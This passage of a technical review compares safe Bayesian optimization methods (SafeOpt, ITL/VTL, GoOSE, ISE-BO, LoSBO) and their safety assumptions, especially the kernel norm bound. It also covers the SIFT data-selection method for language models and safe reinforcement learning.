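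The two methods certify settings as safe in different ways. SafeOpt certifies a new setting from a single safe one, using a constant that applies everywhere and in every direction. If g is flat along one parameter and steep along another, the constant has to fit the steep one, which makes expansion along the flat one slower than necessary. The other method certifies settings with the Gaussian process, which combines all the measurements and adapts its uncertainty to where they were taken.

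Heuristic SafeOpt also certifies settings with the Gaussian process, but it counts a setting as an expander only if a single optimistic measurement there could certify a new one. Suppose two seed settings are uncorrelated, each has covariance 0.7 with an uncertified setting, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. With β = 2 and no noise, the most optimistic result at either seed is 2. This would raise the mean at the uncertified setting to 1.4 and leave a standard deviation of 0.71, for a lower bound of −0.03, so neither seed is an expander. But measuring both seeds would certify the setting even if each result were only 0.5, since the mean would be 0.7, the standard deviation 0.14 and the lower bound 0.42. With that setting as its target, ITL would measure both seeds, because the first measurement already gives some information about the target.

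Hübotter and colleagues say that ITL "actively seeks out *multi-step* expansion". But it chooses each trial greedily, without planning several trials ahead, so it can still fail in the ways described earlier.

Another difference is that SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest bounds, whereas ITL tries the setting that most reduces uncertainty at the targets. SafeOpt can therefore get stuck on a noisy setting when the noise is uneven, as in the earlier example, and its analysis assumes uniform noise.

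SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, even toward settings that cannot be the best. In the table above, it could use trials to certify setting 4, which ITL does not target. In practice the difference is smaller, because the potential maximizers tend to encircle the safe set, as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge. Just outside the safe set there are usually settings whose safety the optimizer can never determine. Since it cannot try them, it cannot rule out that they perform very well, so they stay in the target space and ITL keeps expanding fairly evenly on all sides.

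For this reason, Hübotter and his co-authors also tried a more focused target space, based on Thompson sampling. In each round, the program draws several random functions from the model and uses the best safe setting of each as a target. The chance that a draw selects a given setting is roughly the probability, under the model, that this setting is the safe optimum. Which version works better depends on the task. Theorem C.34 does not apply directly to the sampled version, because a new draw can add a setting that was not a target in the previous round.

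According to Lemma K.1, if ITL and SafeOpt have the same pessimistic safe set, every setting that SafeOpt's optimistic Lipschitz test could add is also a potential expander. ITL can therefore consider every setting that SafeOpt can, and possibly others that are too far away for the Lipschitz test. The one-line proof has a gap. A potential expander needs an upper bound of at least zero at the new setting, but the proof shows this only at the safe setting from which SafeOpt would expand. The new setting can fail this requirement when the Gaussian process has already ruled it out and the Lipschitz test has not.

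### Crossing an unsafe barrier

With ordinary distance, a Lipschitz rule that certifies x′ from x also certifies every setting on the straight line between them, so it can't certify x′ from x if any setting on that line is unsafe. The Gaussian process can still certify x′ in that case, because two distant settings can be strongly correlated even if the settings between them are unsafe.

Hübotter and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional function with three safe bumps separated by unsafe gaps. SafeOpt and ITL both started with safe settings on two of the bumps. SafeOpt sampled only from its expanders, and ITL used the potential expanders as its target space. After 100 trials, only ITL had found the third bump. SafeOpt sampled near the edges of its safe regions, while ITL sampled at a peak, where a measurement gave the most information about the other bumps.

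The result depends heavily on the prior. The model combined a known upward trend with a kernel built from a sine wave, so it already encoded where the bumps were, and mainly their height was left to learn. A common kernel such as the squared-exponential would not have helped much. Its correlation between two settings three length scales apart is about 0.01, so a measurement on one side of a gap that wide gives almost no information about the other side. With β = 2, a setting there would need a margin of about 2 prior standard deviations to be reachable.

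The barrier comes from using ordinary distance, although Hübotter and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of Lipschitz-based methods. Under the kernel distance above, two peaks of the sine wave are almost no distance apart, so a Lipschitz rule could cross the gap too.

### GoOSE, ISE and ISE-BO

Turchetta and colleagues had already tried to make SafeOpt's exploration more direct with GoOSE, an algorithm that is added to an ordinary, unsafe optimizer. If GoOSE cannot yet certify that a setting the optimizer suggests is safe, it tests safe settings that could help until it has either certified the suggestion or ruled it out. It therefore expands the safe set only when a suggestion requires it, but its theory still relies on a Lipschitz constant, and it still picks the most uncertain of the useful settings. Hübotter and colleagues point out that it can waste many trials on a distant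 suggestion that turns out to be poor.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) drops the Lipschitz constant. Its method, ISE, picks the trial that gives the most information about whether some other setting is safe, whereas ITL selects for information about the values themselves. ISE does not take performance into account. The paper proves that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it vanishes, and leaves a convergence result like SafeOpt's to future work.

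Two years later, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* for an extended method, ISE-BO, which also takes performance into account. For each safe setting, ISE-BO calculates how much a trial would reveal about the safety of another setting and how much it would reveal about the best achievable value. It then tries the setting where the larger of the two numbers is highest. They prove convergence to the best value in their own reachable set, which they also define through the Gaussian process and without a Lipschitz constant. Theorem 5.1 is therefore not the only guarantee of this kind, and each group describes the other's work as parallel and independent. The main difference is that ISE-BO, like SafeOpt, treats expanding the safe set as a goal in itself and may expand it toward settings that cannot be the best.

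## Experiments, safety assumptions and later use

Hübotter and colleagues compared ITL and VTL with SafeOpt and its successors on three simulated tasks. They scored each method by its regret, the gap between the best safe performance and that of the setting the method would return if it stopped. Ordinary SafeOpt estimated its Lipschitz constant from the Gaussian process, as a user would, while Oracle SafeOpt was given the true constant.

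### Three simulated tasks

The first task has one parameter with 500 possible values, and the same function measures both performance and safety. A method has to enlarge its safe set substantially before it can find the best setting, so regret depended closely on the size of the safe set. ITL and VTL did well. Heuristic SafeOpt did not expand far enough, because it considers only single-step expansion. Oracle SafeOpt was also much slower than ITL, so a badly estimated constant cannot fully explain SafeOpt's slowness. Hübotter and colleagues attribute it to using a single constant for the whole function. GoOSE and ISE-BO also did poorly.

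The second task has two parameters and 2,500 settings, laid out as a round island. The optimizer starts with one observation near the centre and searches for the best view of a coral reef to the north-east without stepping into the sea. ISE did badly because it expands the safe set without regard to the view. On this task, ITL converged faster with targets drawn by Thompson sampling than with all the potential maximizers, though the full set worked better where expanding the safe set was harder.

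In the third task, the optimizer tunes four control parameters of a simulated quadcopter, one per rotor. Each flight lasts three seconds. The drone starts at a height of 1 metre and must move to a point at 2 metres and hover there, without ever dropping below 0.5 metres. A fine grid over all four parameters would be far too large, so in each round the optimizer picked one parameter at random and searched 2,000 values of it. Hübotter and colleagues repeated the task with 25 random seeds, each with a different unknown disturbance. SafeOpt and Oracle SafeOpt were again much slower than ITL, and GoOSE again failed to expand enough. ITL and VTL never broke the height limit. EIC, an optimizer that takes constraints into account but does not enforce them during the search, broke it in 1.6 of the first 50 trials on average.

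Across the three tasks, ITL and VTL matched or outperformed the best competing method. VTL performed slightly better, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to how the safe set is defined: the variance at each point determines whether that point is included.

The developers ran these comparisons themselves, all in simulation and with at most four parameters. EIC is a weak baseline for safety because it isn't designed to avoid violations. The 25 safe runs are also weak evidence for a guarantee that is supposed to hold with high probability. If one run in twenty were unsafe, 25 independent runs would still all be safe 28% of the time.

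### The norm bound

In the quadcopter task, Hübotter and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of calculating it from the theorem. In the theorem, β is B, the assumed limit on the norm, plus a noise term. With the noise in this task, a prior variance of 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise term is at most about 1.5 over the first 50 trials. Setting β = 10 therefore amounts to assuming a norm of at most about 8.5.

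It is hard to tell whether the drone's constraint satisfies this. A function that equals 1 at 100 settings has a norm of at least about 10 if the kernel treats those settings as nearly uncorrelated. The constraint's prior mean was −0.5, so the relevant norm is that of the drone's lowest height during the flight. If that height is at least 0.5 metres at 300 nearly uncorrelated settings, the norm is above 8.5. This is quite possible with four parameters and a length scale of 0.1. The flights could still be safe, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

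In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) consider this a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that could be used to derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4.

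Such a rule can fail in the first section's example of neighbouring settings. With β = 2, one trial with g = 1 was just enough to certify a neighbour with correlation 0.9. But a function with norm 2.5 can equal 1 at the tried setting and −0.1 at the neighbour.

To see how often this happens, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own alternative. Final performance ranges from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

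| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

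On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 broke the safety limit. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the number fell to 1,338, although the chosen δ allowed for only 1%. The correct norm removed the violations, but almost a third of the runs then failed to start. Choosing a very large norm as a precaution doesn't solve the problem either, since doubling the norm stopped more than two thirds of the runs.

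The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs when the model's length scale was four times too long. They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, which is below that average, so one of the figures must be wrong. Using a different family of kernels with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance.

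LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose trials, but not to certify settings as safe. To certify settings, it subtracts a known noise bound from each measured value and applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to the result. If the noise bound and the Lipschitz constant L are correct, every certified setting is certain to be safe, whatever the kernel or β.

However, LoSBO again requires the user to know L. Fiedler and colleagues argue, in effect, that engineers often have some idea of how fast a quantity can change, while nobody has an intuition for the norm. LoSBO has no proof of convergence, and like SafeOpt it cannot cross an unsafe gap.

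The criticism applies to ITL and VTL at least as much as to SafeOpt, although Fiedler and colleagues tested only SafeOpt variants. Theorem 5.1 also assumes the right kernel and a known norm bound. In the tests above, SafeOpt also had a valid Lipschitz constant and still failed, because its lower bounds at supposedly safe settings were wrong. ITL and VTL rely on the Gaussian process even for untried settings. If the assumed norm is too low by 5, the bounds are too narrow by five standard deviations on each side, and the standard deviation is largest far from the measurements.

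ITL could choose its trials from a safe set that LoSBO certifies, since LoSBO's safety proof holds for any choice within that set. But Theorem 5.1 would then no longer guarantee convergence.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the main conclusion that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on a numerical norm bound.

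### Estimating the norm and the noise

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm bound from the data. In each round, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms, at most about 8% of the total with the chosen settings, and uses the largest remaining norm as the bound. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can only make the bound more cautious. As the measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound tightens. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier method from the same group, also estimated the norm but had no safety proof for the whole algorithm.

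In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimated norm was too low for two of them. The researchers then compared their method with SafeOpt on six simulated control problems with one to eight parameters. With a low assumed norm, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit, in one case by crashing a lunar lander. It mostly explored too little or stopped early when the assumed norm was high. The researchers' method stayed safe and improved performance on all six problems. It also tuned two parameters of a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

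The proof assumes that the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions, instead of assuming that the norm is known. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produced the true function, so this assumption amounts to a prior belief about it. The 200 test functions came from much the same kind of generator as the program's own, so that test favours the program. With the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is lower than a typical δ would suggest. The user also still has to choose the kernel.

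The remaining assumption in Theorem 5.1 is that the noise has a known level and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, drop the restriction on the tails. In each round, their method draws many samples from a model of the noise and takes the largest as the limit on the noise. It then calculates β from these limits. The user must still know the norm, and must know the noise distribution well enough to sample from it.

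In their example, where the noise was heavy-tailed and varied between settings, a standard algorithm made unsafe trials and the new one did not. But the standard algorithm ran with a noise parameter of 0.00001, while the real noise at the setting 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The wrong noise level may therefore explain the failure better than the heavy tails do.

### Choosing training data

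In the 2024 paper's other application, which has no safety constraint, Hübotter and colleagues adapted a pretrained image classifier to ten of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures. The targets were unlabelled pictures from those ten categories, and the sample space was the labelled training set. To apply ITL, they treated the network as a linear function of its last-layer features, which turns it into a Gaussian process. After 100 rounds of ten pictures each, accuracy was about 87.5% with ITL, 82.5% with random choice, and 83.2% with BADGE, which picks varied pictures without regard to the targets. ITL also found pictures from the ten categories at more than twice the rate of a search for the most similar pictures.

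Later that year, Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) applied the same rule to language models in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*. Their algorithm, SIFT, briefly trains a model on a few texts relevant to each prompt, just before the model responds. The prompt is the only target, so ITL and VTL make the same selection, and SIFT picks the text that leaves the least variance at the prompt. The usual method is nearest-neighbour retrieval, which takes the texts most similar to the prompt even if they repeat each other. For a question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children, nearest-neighbour retrieval chose two texts about his age, while SIFT chose one about his age and one about his children.

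The main test used the Pile, a collection with 210 million training texts, and GPT-2, a small model that was already old in 2024. For each prompt, SIFT chose 50 texts from the 200 nearest neighbours. After the extra training, prediction error in bits per byte was 73.5% of its original level with SIFT and 78.3% with nearest neighbours. The gain varied widely with the kind of text. On grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the error fell to 53.8% with SIFT and 84.9% with nearest neighbours, while on court opinions and mathematics problems the two methods did equally well. Uncertainty sampling among the same 200 neighbours left the error at 80.2% overall, so targeting the prompt helped even after the nearest-neighbour search had removed most irrelevant texts.

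The convergence theorem also carries over to SIFT. Here the irreducible uncertainty is what would remain after training on everything in the collection. But the theorem describes a simplified linear model, while the actual training changes the whole network.

### Safe reinforcement learning

Yarden As and Andreas Krause, who helped write the 2024 paper, have also worked on safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by acting repeatedly in an environment. The unknown function here is the dynamics, which determine how each action changes the environment's state.

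*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two predecessors of its own algorithm. ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) first explores to gather information, then commits to a policy that is guaranteed to be nearly optimal. Wendl and colleagues (2026) instead reward the program for informative behaviour while it learns, and prove that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. According to Vignola and colleagues, such methods are often too cautious, and the size of the exploration reward needs careful tuning.

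Their own algorithm draws several possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it satisfies tightened safety constraints under all of them. It explores by requiring each policy to collect a minimum amount of information along its path, rather than by adding an exploration reward. If the best-performing policy already meets this requirement, the algorithm uses it. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. They also report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot. "Safe" here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit, which is weaker than SafeOpt's requirement that every trial satisfy the constraint.

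The proof again assumes a suitable kernel, normally distributed noise and a known norm bound B, this time on the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe under all dynamics the prior allows. B matters even more here because it determines how many dynamics the program has to draw to be confident that one of them is close to the true dynamics. For a system with four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 8,900 draws if B is 2 and almost 200 million if B is 3. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee then no longer applies.

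Unlike SIFT, this algorithm does not use the transductive rule. Vignola and colleagues cite the 2024 paper only for the point that an optimistic learner may never expand its safe set far enough to include the best solution. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, mention transductive active learning only in their survey of related work. They use the variance of a Gaussian process to decide which new demonstrations a robot needs, but they calculate that variance at each candidate situation and prefer the uncertain ones, which is closer to uncertainty sampling than to ITL or VTL.
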